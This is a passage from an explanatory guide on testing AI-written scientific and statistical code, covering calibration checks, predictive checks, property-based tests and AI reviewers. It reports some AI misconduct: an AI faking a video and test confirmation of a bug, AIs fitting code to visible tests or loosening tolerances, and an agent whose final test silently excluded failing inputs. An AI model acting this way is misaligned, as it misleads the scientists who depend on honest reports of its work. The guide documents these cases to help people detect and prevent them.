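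The eight remaining ranks showed no obvious fault, but with so few, the true coverage of the program's 90% intervals for one parameter could have been anywhere from 40% to 93%. Modrák therefore simulated another 100 datasets, 69 of which gave usable fits.

### A program that ignores its data

Suppose a mistake in the AI's code makes the balance program return draws from the prior without ever reading the data, y. The planted offset also comes from the prior, so its ranks are uniform, the coverage is exactly 95%, and the program passes.

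*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that SBC can detect this fault if the tester ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameter. Many statisticians had thought for years that SBC never could. The most useful such quantity is the log-likelihood, the score introduced earlier for how well a parameter value explains the data. For the balance, it is −(y − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so it is higher for offsets closer to the reading.

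The tester calculates this score for the planted offset and each of the 99 draws, then ranks the planted offset as before. If the program is correct, these ranks are also uniform, because the planted offset and the draws are still interchangeable. If the program returns draws from the prior, the planted offset scores higher than a draw about 70% of the time, because it produced y and the draws are unrelated to y. The planted offset's average rank is then 69 instead of 49.5, a difference of nearly five standard errors with 50 fits.

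The ranks of the offset itself don't show the fault because two errors cancel. The planted offset tends to be above the draws when the reading is high and below them when the reading is low.

Modrák and colleagues tested several such faults on a model with two correlated parameters:

- A program that ignored all the data passed on both parameters, but the log-likelihood exposed it after a handful of fits.
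- When the program ignored only one of three data points, the log-likelihood needed about 20 fits.
- When it ignored one of 20, the log-likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 fits. The likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly.
- A program that got each parameter right but ignored the correlation between them also passed on both parameters. The log-likelihood exposed it first, followed by quantities such as their sum and difference.

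A common mistake is a loop that skips one row of the data. In a large dataset, this may change the posterior too little for simulation-based calibration to detect with any realistic number of fits. A known-answer test on a tiny dataset is a better way to find it.

Checking the log-likelihood can also be a slow way to find a fault in the prior. Modrák and colleagues adapted an example from a discussion among Stan users, who wanted a set of proportions that add up to 1 and increase from first to last. Changing variables requires a correction factor, and one derivation had an exponent that was too small by one. The results were only slightly biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the error. Checks on the smallest proportion and the prior density found it much sooner than checks on the log-likelihood did.

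They recommend ranking every parameter and the log-likelihood by default, plus a few quantities that matter for the research. For any wrong posterior, some quantity would expose it, but finding the ideal one requires already knowing the correct posterior. Testing dozens of quantities also makes false alarms more likely.

### Checking near the observed data

A broad prior can generate datasets that look nothing like the real one. A program may fail on these without any harm to the research, or it may do well on most of them and badly on data like those the scientist has. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore propose a version that concentrates on the observed data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) sets out the steps:

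1. Fit the program to the real data and take a draw from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new dataset from that draw.
3. Fit the program again, to the real and simulated data together.
4. Find the rank of the original draw among the new ones, and repeat.

This works because the posterior from the real data acts as the prior for the simulated data. If the balance's real reading were 1.5 grams too high, the planted offsets would come from a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and variance 1/2 instead of the original prior. After a simulated reading y′, the correct posterior has mean (1.5 + y′)/3 and variance 1/3, and the ranks must again be uniform. A program that ignored both readings would still pass on the offset, so the tester should rank the log-likelihood too.

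Säilynoja and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simple model of grouped data, a model based on differential equations, and a neuroscience model that uses neural networks to approximate the posterior. The second fit uses more data than the scientist has, so it is not quite the same problem as the original. The method starts from real data but cannot show whether the model describes them well, because the ranks are uniform for any observed data if the program computes the model's posterior correctly.

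### Comparing the model with real data

Suppose a scientist counts insects in 100 traps. The counts average 4 and have a variance of 12, because the insects cluster in some places. The AI writes a program that uses a Poisson distribution, in which the variance always equals the mean. SBC simulates Poisson counts, fits a Poisson model to them and gets uniform ranks. It would get the same result whether the real variance were 4 or 400, because SBC never uses the real counts.

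This is misspecification, meaning that the statistical model's assumptions do not match the process that produced the data. The program's reported uncertainty will be too small by a factor of about √3, so its 95% intervals for the average count will contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

A posterior predictive check can reveal the problem. The tester fits the program to the real data, simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Nearly all the simulated datasets would have a variance between about 2.5 and 6, so the real value of 12 would stand out. The tester has to choose a summary that the model could get wrong. Comparing the averages would not reveal the problem, because the program has fitted the average.

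Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how well such checks work on 20 pairs of Bayesian programs. Each pair had one correct program and one that ran but contained a planted error. The 14 types of error included using a Poisson distribution for counts that vary too much to fit it, leaving out a variable, and using a normal distribution for data with extreme values. Each pair had ten random datasets, for a total of 200 cases.

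| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| SBC | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics, such as R-hat | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Predictions of new data | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| All of these except unit tests and SBC | 88% | 2% |

SBC flagged correct programs as often as faulty ones, so it did not help identify these errors. But this is not a fair measure of how well SBC finds coding mistakes, because Xu and colleagues simulated the data from each program's own prior and likelihood, which meant the test could only detect sampler failures. If a scientist writes the simulator from the model they asked for, SBC also checks whether the program implements that model. It would then have caught some of the planted errors, such as a slope whose prior was tightly centred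 on −20. It would still miss the Poisson error if the scientist had asked for a Poisson model.

The 0% for unit tests also needs to be read with caution. These tests checked only that the program compiled, ran and returned finite output of the right shape, so they could not have caught any of the errors. A known-answer test would be much stricter.

The 88% is also higher than a scientist could expect in practice, because it depends on comparing each program's predictions of new data with those of the correct program, which the scientist would not have. Without that comparison, the checks caught 62%. Adding a comparison with a simple classical regression raised this to 68%, and an automatic search through a small library of standard models raised it to 78%. Even with the correct program available, the checks caught only 26% of the cases in which a program used the wrong formula to link the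 predictors to the outcome, because such programs often still reproduced the summaries that the checks compared.

### Misspecified programs that AI models wrote

Xu and colleagues then asked nine AI models to write 45 programs each from scratch, using plain descriptions that did not hint at the right distribution. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran, and between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of those were misspecified, judging by how well they predicted new data compared with a correct program. A statistician who got the same descriptions and did not look at the data might well have made some of the same choices, and newer AI models may do better. Still, these error rates are high for programs that run without any sign of a problem.

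The researchers also compared ways of getting an AI to repair its program. One column of the table covers only the planted errors that a reader could not see from the code alone. The other covers 98 misspecified programs that seven of the more capable models had written.

| What the AI was told | Planted errors repaired | Own errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All unit tests pass | 27% | 36% |
| The model may be wrong | 36% | 46% |
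| Unit tests pass, plus a summary of the data | not tested | 46% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian models | not tested | 63% |
| A review by another AI | not tested | 71% |
| Which features of the data the model fails to reproduce | 46% | 84% |

The LLMs did worse when told that all tests passed than when given no test results, presumably because the message suggested that nothing needed fixing. On the planted errors, this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 75% of these errors when told only that the model might be wrong, 25% when told that the tests passed, and 100% when given the detailed feedback. GPT-5.1 repaired 33%, 33% and 92%, respectively.

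The weakest models could rarely use the detailed feedback to write a better program, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired more of its own errors without it, though the number of programs was small. The practical lesson for scientists is to tell the AI exactly what failed, for example that the real counts have a variance of 12 while the fitted model produces at most about 6. The feedback in the experiment described such symptoms without saying how to fix them.

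### How two AI-written Bayesian analyses were checked

*AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which an AI turns a plain description of a Bayesian model into a sampler. The system assembles the sampler from ready-made parts to reduce mistakes, and asks the user to confirm the formulas before generating any code. The code then goes through more than 20 code checks and a trial run on one simulated dataset. In the trial, two chains must agree, with an R-hat below 1.05. The sampler fails if two or more summaries, such as the average and the standard deviation, fall outside the range the fitted model predicts. If any check fails, the AI revises the code, with up to five attempts by default.

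With this procedure, the system produced samplers that passed the checks for all 136 models in a benchmark. Zou and colleagues then ran each sampler on 100 new datasets and, for all but three models, compared its draws with those of an established program. The two agreed closely for nearly every model. Without the checks during generation, only 28 of 80 samplers would have passed them afterwards. Some of the checks concern efficiency or comments in the code, so not all of the other 52 would have given wrong answers.

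The procedure does not include SBC, and the trial run would miss some errors that SBC catches. If a sampler for the balance used the variance, 0.5, as the standard deviation, both chains would make the same mistake and R-hat would be close to 1. Its simulated readings would have a standard deviation of 1.12 instead of 1.22, too small a difference to notice on one dataset. One of the code checks is for this kind of confusion, but an AI does the checking. Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can remain, and recommend comparing the results with an established program before using them to confirm a finding.

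Bob Carpenter, one of Stan's developers, describes a simpler case in *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galielo’s inclined plane experiment*. He spent a couple of minutes typing a request, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the whole study in under five. The study, *Estimating g from Galileo’s Water Clock* (2026), estimates g from a ball rolling down a slope, using the weight of water that drains from a vessel to measure the time. Carpenter could not fault the mathematics or the code, and would have given a student an A for it.

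The study's only test is one simulated dataset of 25 rolls with g set to 9.81. The estimate is 9.83, with a standard deviation of 0.09. This is a good sign, but a program that reported half the correct uncertainty would also have passed. SBC would have taken little compute here, since drawing from the posterior took about 0.05 seconds.

Neither test would reveal a wrong assumption that the simulator and the program share. The simulator and the program both calculate a rolling ball's acceleration by dividing that of a ball sliding without friction by 1.4, which is correct for a solid ball on a flat surface. But Galileo's ball rolled in a groove. If it rested on the groove's edges, each half a radius from the centre line, the correct factor would be 1.53, and the program would estimate g at about 8.96 from real data. A posterior predictive check would not reveal the error either, because the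 wrong factor and the wrong g would together predict exactly the right times.

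## Testing properties that must hold for any input

Every test so far has needed an exact known answer, chosen function or planted parameter to compare with. Scientists often have none of these, but they usually know rules that every correct output must obey. For example, an epidemic program might move 1,000 people between three groups (susceptible, infected and recovered). Nobody knows beforehand how many people will be infected, but the groups must add up to 1,000 at every step. Such a rule is called a property, and a property-based test checks it on many generated inputs.

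### Properties a scientist can state

| Property | Example | A fault that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | The three groups always add up to 1,000 | New infections join one group without leaving the other |
| Symmetry | Reversing the heating along the rod reverses its temperatures | A mistake at one end only |
| Change of units | A fall takes equally long in metres and in feet | A constant that is only right in metres |
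| Order of rows | Shuffling the measurements leaves their average unchanged | Skipping the first row as if it were a header |
| Limiting behaviour | Drag makes the ball take longer to fall, and the delay shrinks to nothing as the drag approaches zero | Drag with the wrong sign |
| Round trip | Saving a table and loading it again gives the same table | Dates whose day and month swap places |
| Other relations between two runs | Doubling every measurement doubles the standard deviation | Returning the variance, which quadruples |

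Conservation is often the easiest property to check. Suppose 990 people are susceptible and 10 are infected, and in one day 5 people catch the disease and 1 recovers. The susceptible, infected and recovered groups should then be 985, 14 and 1. If the AI left out the line that subtracts new infections from the susceptible group, the program gives 990, 14 and 1, which add up to 1,005 instead of 1,000.

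Several of these rules compare two runs. The tester runs the program, changes the input in a known way, runs it again and checks that the output has changed as the rule requires. Computer scientists call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) dates the idea to 1998 and points out that one relation can check any number of generated inputs without any known answers.

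Changing the units can reveal mistakes that don't show up in ordinary runs. Suppose the falling-ball program adds g to the speed at each step instead of g × step. With a step of one second, a ball moving at 10 metres per second speeds up to 19.81 either way. If the tester then measures time in half-seconds, the speed becomes 5, g becomes 2.4525 and the step becomes 2. The correct formula gives 5 + 2.4525 × 2 = 9.905 metres per half-second, which is still 19.81 metres per second. The faulty one gives 7.4525 metres per half-second, or 14.905 metres per second.

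MOM6, a program that simulates the ocean, has this test built into its code. As its *Testing* page explains, the developers multiply each kind of unit by its own power of two and convert the results back at the end. Computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying by a power of two causes no rounding, and the answers should match those of an unscaled run to the last bit. The developers have varied the factors from 2⁻¹⁴⁰ to 2¹⁴⁰ (about 10⁴²), and the answers matched.

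MOM6's developers also rotate the simulated ocean by 90 degrees to find code that treats east–west differently from north–south. Rounding can make correct code fail this test. If a programmer averages four neighbouring values by calculating (A + B) + (C + D), the program adds different pairs first after the rotation, and the last digits may change. The developers therefore add the diagonal pairs first, (A + D) + (B + C), because the rotation doesn't change which values are paired.

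### How a property-based testing tool works

Hypothesis is a Python library that automates such tests. The tester, or an AI, writes down the rule and the range of inputs for which it should hold. The library then takes three steps:

1. It generates random inputs, 100 by default, including awkward ones that the tester may not have thought of.
2. It runs the program on each input and checks the rule.
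3. If the rule fails, it tries simpler versions of the failing input and keeps any that still fail, until it finds nothing simpler.

The third step is shrinking. The library's documentation illustrates it with the false rule that every whole number from 0 to 200 is less than 50. The first failure might be 137, but the library reports 50, the smallest number that breaks the rule.

Shrinking is especially useful to someone who has not read the code, because almost everything left in the shrunk input matters to the failure. Hughes (2020) tests the false rule that reversing a list leaves it unchanged in *How to Specify It!*. QuickCheck, the tool that pioneered this kind of testing, almost always reports the list [0, 1]. The rule can fail only if the list has two different numbers, and 0 and 1 are the simplest two.

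### Tolerances and meaningful inputs

Requiring two results to be exactly equal is usually too strict. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the same numbers in reverse order gives 0.6. A test that shuffles the rows and compares the totals therefore needs a tolerance, such as one part in a billion.

A relative tolerance doesn't work when the correct result is zero, as it is where Nguyen's curve passes through zero. For a total that should be zero, the tester can instead compare the error with the size of the numbers being added.

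The tolerance must also allow for errors in measuring the property itself. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks that imitate simulations of a fluid flowing past a cylinder. In an incompressible fluid, the flow into any small region must equal the flow out. But when the researchers measured this on the grid, even the reference simulation broke the rule noticeably. They therefore checked only that the network did no worse than the reference, instead of setting an absolute limit.

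A rule also holds only for certain inputs, and a failure outside them is a false alarm. When the same researchers simulated air flowing around a wing, they dropped the rule because the air was compressible. Many false alarms have simpler causes. Hypothesis may report that a sorting program fails on the list [1.0, nan, 0], where "nan" is an undefined value that can't be ordered. It might also try a height of 10³⁰⁸ metres for the falling ball. Four times that height is more than double precision can store, so the fall time would not double as it should.

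The tester can avoid this by asking for heights between, say, 0.1 and 1,000 metres. For more complicated conditions, the tester can have Hypothesis discard unsuitable inputs and generate others to replace them. An AI may instead write a test that stops when the input is unsuitable. Hypothesis counts this as a pass, so a test could report 100 passes after checking the rule only a few times. A scientist can ask the AI to make the test print how many inputs it checked the rule on.

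Restricting the inputs too much hides real faults. The one-pass variance formula would pass tests on whole numbers up to 1,000 but fail on times in seconds since 1970. Hughes compared properties and also found that versions excluding the awkward cases missed faults that the full versions caught.

### A table merge written by an AI

Suppose an ecologist has emptied 200 insect traps. One table lists each trap's number and catch in grams, and another lists trap numbers and habitats. The ecologist asks an AI for a script that adds each trap's habitat to the catch table. A few traps have no recorded habitat, and a few appear twice in the habitat table with the same habitat. The result should have one row for every trap in the catch table, with the habitat left blank where it is unknown.

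The ecologist can write down four properties before seeing any code:

- **Row count:** the merged table has as many rows as the catch table.
- **No duplicates:** no trap number appears twice.
- **Total:** the catches add up to the same weight as before.
- **Shuffling:** rearranging the rows of either table does not change which catch and habitat each trap gets.

Each property exposes different faults:

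| Fault in the script | Row count | No duplicates | Total | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops traps that have no habitat | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Repeats traps that appear twice in the habitat table | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Drops one trap and repeats another | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sets the catch to zero where the habitat is unknown | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
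| Matches the tables by row position instead of trap number | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sorts one table as numbers and the other as text, then matches by position | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A check on the total can also pass by luck, for example if the code drops one trap and repeats another that caught the same weight. If the test generates many tables, this is unlikely to happen in all of them.

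The shrunk inputs would make the causes fairly obvious. If the script drops traps that have no habitat, the library should shrink the failing input to one trap and an empty habitat table. If the script matches by position, the library should shrink the input to two traps in different habitats.

The script in the last row passes all four tests even though most of its habitats are wrong. It sorts the traps as numbers (1, 2, 3) in one table and as text (1, 10, 100) in the other, so trap 2 gets the habitat of trap 10. Shuffling the rows makes no difference because the script sorts them first. A fifth test, a kind of round trip, would expose the mistake by checking that every pair of trap and habitat in the merged table also appears in the original habitat table.

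The generated tables have to contain the cases that matter. If the library picked 20 trap numbers for each table from a million possible numbers, the tables would almost never share a trap, so the tests would barely test merging. If it picked them from 1 to 30, about 13 would match. Hughes measured a similar problem in a program that looks up values by key. With the standard generator, the key was present in only 21% of tests. Choosing keys from a smaller range raised this to 55%.

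A failure may also reveal a contradiction in the data. Suppose the habitat table lists trap 7 once as meadow and once as forest. A script that keeps the first entry would fail the shuffling test, because its result depends on the order of the rows. No script could determine from the table which entry is right. The ecologist might want the script to stop with an error instead, and would then exclude contradictory entries from the shuffling test.

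Matching by position caused errors in a set of Python scripts published in 2014. The scripts predicted the signals of molecules in nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. They had to match files of energies with files of predicted signals, and relied on the order in which the computer listed them, which depends on the operating system. For the same molecule, the scripts gave the correct value of 173.2 on Windows 10 but 172.7 on one version of macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux, according to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*. Chemistry World reported that more than 150 papers had cited the code, though not all of them had necessarily used it. Shuffling the list of files and rerunning the scripts could have exposed the fault on a single computer.

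### Wrong programs that satisfy the rules

The main weakness of testing a property is that many wrong programs also satisfy it. If the epidemic program's infection rate were ten times too high, 50 people would catch the disease on the first day instead of 5. The groups would be 940, 59 and 1, which still add up to 1,000. Similarly, a diffusion solver with the wrong coefficient still conserves mass. A program that always returns zero passes even more tests, including those for reversing the rod, shuffling the rows and doubling the measurements.

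Hughes measured how much this matters with eight faulty versions of a program that stores values in a tree-shaped structure. Rules that only required the output to be a valid tree missed five of the eight faults. A program that always returned an empty tree would pass all of them. Three stronger kinds of rule each caught every fault, but some needed many more generated inputs to do so:

| What the rule compares | Average number of inputs before a failure |
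|---|---|
| The output with that of a simpler program | 6 |
| The outputs of two related calls | 56 |
| The output with the input of the same call | 77 |

The simpler program did well because it determines the whole answer. It can be slow as long as it is easy to get right. For the trap data, a separately written program could go through the catches one at a time and search the habitat table for each one.

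Li, Yang and colleagues planted ten faults in a fluid-flow network and its data processing. Testing the conservation rule revealed faults in the boundary conditions and the scaling of the data, while testing mirror symmetry revealed mixed-up physical quantities and wrong connections between grid points. Testing a third rule, that renumbering the grid points must not change the flow, revealed none of the ten. None of the faults depended on the numbering, so the network satisfied this rule with or without them.

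It therefore helps to check several kinds of property and at least one known answer. Working out a single day of the epidemic by hand would be enough to show that the infection rate is ten times too high.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for combining property-based tests with ordinary tests that have known answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds for 16 short programs, all of which failed in unusual cases. Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 faults, and together they caught 13. The sample is small, and the researchers had removed any defective tests first.

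### Properties that an AI proposes

Thinking of good properties is often the hardest part, and an AI can help. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a program and its documentation, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis and decides whether each failure is a real bug. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

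Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports. They judged 56% valid (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers (19% to 45%). The rate for all 984 is probably somewhat lower, because they drew the sample from the 80% that an AI had scored highest. The reports were also hard to judge, and the reviewers' agreement before they discussed their differences was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI's scores were useful for choosing which reports to read first, since 18 of the 21 with the highest score were valid.

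One of the bugs was in NumPy, on which much scientific Python code depends. Its `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that describes, for example, how long a drifting particle takes to reach a given point, so the draws should never be negative. The agent checked this with 1,000 draws at a time and found negative values when the mean was 100 million. They came from subtracting nearly equal numbers, as in the one-pass variance formula, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. The agent's own sketch of a fix replaced negative draws with zero, which would have passed the test without making the draws more accurate, but the agent also suggested a more stable formula.

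Another report shows how a plausible rule can be wrong. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found that a date library gave a Friday, 19 April, for the year 2480. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The function was giving the date in the old Julian calendar, and 19 April 2480 in that calendar is Sunday 5 May in the modern one.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs. These included PyTorch and JAX, which many scientists use for numerical work, and databases, compilers, system software and programs that run language models. They compared the agent with Proptest-AI, which writes tests from the documentation but does not run them. They picked 30 failures at random from each tool and judged that 30%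 of the agent's were real bugs, compared with 13% of Proptest-AI's. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

In a larger search covering 742 features, an AI filtered the agent's failures, and the researchers read each remaining candidate and reproduced the bug before reporting it. They filed 180 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| New bug, confirmed by the maintainers | 65 |
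| Confirmed, but others had also reported it | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Awaiting a decision | 68 |

The maintainers rejected only 2% of the reports, even though most of the failures in the earlier sample were false alarms. A scientist who skips the filtering and reading should expect a false-alarm rate closer to the earlier sample's. Of the 180 bugs, only 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or programs that never finished, and the rest were wrong results.

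The researchers also classified 500 of the agent's tests. In 54% of cases the main check was a condition on a single output, such as a value staying within a range. Another 21% compared two related runs, 19% compared the program with another implementation, and 3.5% checked a round trip. The documentation stated the property in 78% of cases. A new script written by an AI may have no documentation except what the same AI wrote, so the agent would have much less information about which properties should hold.

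Naziri and colleagues also noticed that the agent found and reported that a PyTorch function failed when it had no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such inputs. Anyone who ran only that test would have seen it pass. Scientists should therefore ask for every failure the AI found and every kind of input it excluded.

When an AI derives properties from the code, it can also mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 25 applications that AI agents had built from written requirements. Their agent had to write its first properties from the requirements before it could open the code. They compared it with a version of Maaz and colleagues' agent that was given only the code. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.

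| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Distinct bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

Together, the two agents found 169 different bugs, but they had only 70 in common. The bugs that only the first agent found were mostly errors in logic or in how the application's state changed over time. Nearly half of the bugs that only the second agent found involved malformed or extreme inputs.

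The source of the rule matters, as a bug in a chat application shows. The requirements allowed members with the right permission to remove others of equal rank. The code that removed a member followed this rule, but the code that decided whether to show the button did not. Both agents noticed the contradiction, but the one that had seen only the code proposed changing the correct removal code to match the faulty button code.

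The applications were imitations of sites such as Instagram and GitHub, not scientific programs, and another AI decided which failures were real bugs. The researchers checked 25 of its decisions by hand and agreed that all the bugs were real. The agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so reading the requirements first may not explain the whole difference. On a second set of programs, ordinary Python libraries with 365 planted bugs, both agents received the documentation and the gap nearly disappeared, with the first finding 88% of the bugs and the second 85%.

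A scientist's requirements are the description of the analysis, so it helps to write that description in detail and have an AI derive properties from it before any code exists. Shukla and colleagues had their agent keep its properties in a plain-language list. A scientist can check such a list for wrong or missing rules without reading the program or the tests.

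## Whether the tests themselves can be trusted

A passing test is good evidence only if its expected answer is right and a faulty program would have failed it. When an AI writes both the tests and the program, neither condition is certain.

### When the same misreading enters both

Suppose an ecologist asks an AI for a script that calculates the average yearly growth of an animal population. In a small trial dataset, the population goes from 100 to 150 and then to 75, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall. The script averages the two percentages and gives 0%, even though the population has lost a quarter of its animals. The ecologist meant the steady rate that turns 100 animals into 75 in two years, which is √0.75 − 1, or a fall of 13.4% a year. If the AI also writes the test, it will probably work out the expected answer in the same way as the script, and the test will pass.

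If an AI misreads the problem and writes both the code and the test, the test can pass wrong code because both contain the same mistake. This happened when the AI derived a source term from its own wrong coefficient. More tests from the same AI would not help much, because they would probably repeat the misreading.

An AI writes worse tests if it sees the program first. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had language models write ten tests for each of 164 short programming problems. Each problem had five solutions, from fully correct to mostly wrong, and good tests should rank the correct one first. The best model, o3-mini, did this for 88% of the problems without seeing any solution. When the researchers showed the models a solution that might be wrong, every model they tried wrote much worse tests. The models tended to follow the solution even when the instructions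 warned them not to. Newer models may be harder to mislead.

A separate AI session that was never given the code avoids this bias but is not fully independent. Two sessions of the same model have the same training, so they may interpret an unclear request the same way. If the ecologist asks only for "average yearly growth", both may average the percentages.

Programs written by different people are more likely to expose each other's mistakes. In *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, Kelly, Gray and Shao cite a case in which nine companies wrote software based on the same algorithm and got nine significantly different answers, mostly because of coding mistakes.

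### How well AI models write tests for engineering code

The finite element method divides an object, such as a bridge, into small pieces and combines the equations for all of them. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *FEM-Bench*, gave ten AI models 33 tasks from a first graduate course on this and related methods. For each task, a model wrote a program and, separately, a set of tests. A test succeeded only if the correct program passed it and every deliberately wrong version supplied for that test failed it. The table shows four of the ten models:

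| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 73.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18% | 37.2% |

Even with the best models, more than a quarter of the tests either rejected correct code or accepted a wrong version. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that writing good tests is at least as hard as writing the programs. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 fit that view, but GPT-5 was better at writing tests than programs.

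A reasonable test can miss a fault, as one of the tasks shows. The program calculates a beam's stiffness, and a wrong version swaps the beam's resistance to bending up and down with its resistance to bending sideways. A test with a square beam would miss the swap, because a square beam bends equally easily both ways. The benchmark's own test exposes the mistake by using a beam that, under the same load, bends by 0.032 mm in one direction and 0.021 mm in the other.

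The hardest tasks were about buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of a structure under compression. In the easiest version, where the benchmark supplied all the building blocks, nine of the ten models wrote a correct program, but none of them wrote a successful test for it.

A score of zero for every model could also mean that the benchmark described those tests badly. Such flaws are common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended replacing that popular coding benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, partly because of flawed tests. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

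FEM-Bench gave 2025 models one attempt at each task and no chance to run their code. Newer systems that can run and revise their tests may do better. But the benchmark specified what each test should check, which a scientist's AI may have to work out itself. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a software engineer's account from 2026, reports that people who care about testing usually rate the tests that AI models write by default as "somewhere between worthless and marginally useful". In the engineer's experience, the results are much better when the user gives the model specific directions about what to vary.

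### Keeping the tests independent

The safest expected answers come from a source other than the AI, such as algebra software, a textbook, a hand calculation, or a colleague who gets the written description but not the code. For the population, a calculator is enough.

An AI can still write the rest of the test, because a test is usually short enough to read even when the program is not. For example, this Python test checks a program that calculates how far a ball falls without air resistance:

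```
for trial in range(300):
    g = random.uniform(1, 25)
    t = random.uniform(0.1, 10)
    expected = 0.5 * g * t**2
    assert abs(fall_distance(g, t) - expected) <= 1e-9 * expected
```

The test chooses 300 random pairs of g and t. The last line stops the test with an error if the program's answer differs from the expected one by more than one part in a billion. A reader needs to check that the formula is right, that the ranges include the values the research will use, and that the tolerance is small enough. If the fourth line were `expected = fall_distance(g, t)`, the test would compare the program with itself, and almost any formula would pass.

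Random values also protect against an AI that can see the tests and might fit the program to them or store the expected answers in it. Drawing new values of g and t for every run makes stored answers useless. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, an article about the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, adds that generated inputs do not share the biases of the agent that wrote the code. New values are also useful when the original test is public. OpenAI found that material from its old benchmark had leaked into the training of AI models, and the same could happen with textbook problems.

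The tester can also keep some tests where the AI cannot open them, and run them only when the AI reports that the program is finished. If the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one, the AI has probably fitted it to the visible tests. The tester should then describe the failure in detail, since a bare "all tests pass" made repairs worse in Xu and colleagues' experiment. This description reveals the hidden test, so the tester needs to replace it with a new one.

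An AI may also make a failing test pass by loosening its tolerance. The tester can prevent this by making the test files read-only and writing down the reason for each tolerance before the first run. A later change should need a new reason, such as a calculation showing that the discretisation error is larger than expected. Avoiding tests that often fail by chance also helps because, as Osmani points out, they train an agent to rerun the test instead of fixing the code.

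The tester should run the tests personally. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives an engineer's first-hand account of asking an AI which change to a program had introduced a bug. The AI named one, said it had confirmed this with a test, and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. The engineer then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the AI had faked the video in an artificial environment built for that purpose.

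### AI reviewers

Another option is to have a second AI look for errors. Its recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. Both matter, because a reviewer that flagged every line of a program would have 100% recall but be useless.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI reviewers on CRED, a benchmark of errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes. A good score is therefore not evidence that an AI can find mistakes in a fluid simulation or a script that merges tables. On papers with a single error, the best recall rose from about 30% in early 2025 to roughly 83% in February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026.

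This is remarkable progress, but recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and an untested program could easily contain several too. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable for deciding when a human could skip the review. The researchers measured precision only on an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure to accompany the 99%.

AI models used to have very poor precision when looking for errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested AI models on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about one in 16 of its reports matched a known error.

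Even a modern reviewer can produce more reports than a scientist has time to check. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* about the company Refine, which used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers accepted by five leading economics journals. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The same article reports that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's AI reviewer found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written papers, though the two exercises are not directly comparable.

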